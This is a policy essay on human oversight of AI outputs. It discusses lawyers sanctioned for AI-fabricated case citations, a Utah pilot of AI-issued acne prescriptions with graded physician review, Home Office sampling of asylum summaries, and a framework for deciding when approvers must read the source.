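Courts in England already require lawyers to check their sources themselves. In June 2025 the High Court ruled in *Ayinde* on two disputes in which lawyers had cited cases that did not exist. Blomfield, in *Judicial Responses to AI-Generated Fabrications in Legal Practice*, takes the ruling to mean that a lawyer must verify every authority independently and cannot blame the software. In *Zhang v. Chen*, a judge in British Columbia similarly ordered a lawyer to pay the extra costs caused by her use of invented cases, although she had not known that ChatGPT could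 invent them.

Fictitious citations became considerably more common in British immigration cases in the second half of 2025, despite the publicity about *Ayinde*, according to the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). ("UK" is the court's name for an anonymous appellant.) The tribunal has therefore changed the form that lawyers use to challenge a decision there. A lawyer must now sign a statement that each cited case exists, can be found from its citation, and supports the point it is cited for. Anyone who signs this and cites a false case should expect a referral to their regulator.

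A lawyer can confirm in seconds that a case exists, but has to read it to know whether it supports the argument. One set of court papers cited a real immigration case to the judge who had decided it, but gave the wrong reference and relied on the case for a point he had not decided.

Reading a cited case takes little time compared with reading an asylum file, and both the opponent and the judge are likely to look it up, so the duty is easier to enforce than Norris's rule for caseworkers. But the signed statement covers only the cases the lawyer cites, so the lawyer can sign it truthfully even if an AI left out a ruling that would have won the appeal.

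### Utah's graded checks on AI prescriptions

A rule can also start strict and loosen with experience. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a Utah pilot, begun in October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and similar treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and after that checks a weekly sample.

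If the physician found no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 patients without an error, the limit would be about 0.6 per cent. That may be good enough for acne creams, where the list excludes the most dangerous mistakes, but it would not be for drugs that can kill. The reviews protect patients only if the physician sees what the patient reported, because the AI's account of a rash could omit the detail that made the cream unsuitable.

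The Home Office also went from checking every summary to checking a sample, but did so after specialists had rejected 9 per cent in the pilot. The accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on how many summaries it contains, and 203 were enough to show a serious problem. Critics have focused instead on the sample's small share of all summaries, which Open Rights Group estimates at 0.3 per cent. An organisation that relies on sampling should decide in advance what failure rate would make it stop using the tool or return to full checks.

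### Objections to requiring the source

People tire of checking, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation also wears away the skills that checking requires. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and slowing them down at important points. Requiring the source for only a few decisions leaves reviewers more attention for each. Automatic gates also reduce the load, but they give reviewers little practice on ordinary cases and hide errors in cases the software wrongly treats as clear. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Sending them some ordinary cases at random, and a few with planted errors, would help them stay in practice and catch errors the software missed.

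Reading the source also causes delay, which harms people waiting for asylum or medical treatment. One answer is to require it only for decisions that go against them. Cigna's software could pay a claim without a doctor, while Arizona now requires a medical director to review each refusal on grounds of medical necessity. Asylum caseworkers could similarly read the full transcript before any refusal, though wrong grants also cause harm, and the inspector's 47 cases were all grants.

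AI tools can still save time when users are required to open the source. The Home Office also tested Asylum Policy Search, whose users must open the full country note before relying on it. They reported spending 37 minutes less per case on research than colleagues without the tool. The pilot did not measure how often they opened the notes, but a search tool can save time by finding the right document, even if the user still has to read it.

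Some critics expect officials to comply on paper without reading anything. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites Green's argument that a human in the loop may appear to satisfy legal principles without any evidence that decisions improve. This is a good reason to measure whether reviewers read the source. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct the AI's output, why, and how long they take. It also recommends examining individual cases closely, because a high correction rate isn't proof of good oversight. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes separate counts of the machine errors that reviewers correct, the errors they accept, the correct outputs they needlessly change, and the doubtful cases they pass on. To learn how many errors its reviewers accept, an organisation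 has to recheck some approved cases.

The last objection is that a duty to read gives organisations someone to blame. If a caseworker's targets leave her no time to read 50 pages and she signs that she has read them, she takes responsibility for a failure she could not prevent. The duty should therefore also fall on her employer, which would have to limit her caseload and let her refuse to sign. The Upper Tribunal took a similar approach to law firms when it said that a supervisor who fails to catch a junior's false citations is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses his own.

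### What makes a decision serious

Whether an approver should have to read the source depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the decision, how much the person affected could lose, and whether that person can see and correct the record on which the decision rests. The last factor matters because the person affected may spot a mistake that no reviewer would.

| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | Possible loss | Can the person affected correct the record first? |
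|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing asylum | On appeal, but perhaps not after removal | Freedom or life | The transcript, but not the summary |
| Paying £18,000 to a new account | Often not | £18,000 | The mill does not see the payment |
| Refusing to pay for a $350 test | Yes, on appeal | $350 | No |
| Prescribing an acne cream | Mostly, by stopping it | Usually mild side effects | Yes, if the patient sees what the AI recorded |
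| Running code in a sandbox | Yes | A few minutes | Yes, the developer can read everything |

A sensible rule would require source access when the possible loss is large and the decision is either hard to undo or based on a record that the person cannot correct. Refusing asylum meets all these conditions, so the caseworker should have to read the transcript and have time to do it. The payment to a new account also qualifies, but the manager needs to see only a few facts, such as the account in the contract and the delivery date. For the acne cream and the sandbox, sampling and automatic checks are enough.

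The $350 test is a harder case. The loss is too small to justify a long review of each claim, but an insurer can repeat the same mistake 100,000 times. Sampling suits such decisions if a fault found in the sample obliges the insurer to reopen every similar refusal, including those nobody appealed. Otherwise, sampling would only estimate how many patients the insurer had wronged.
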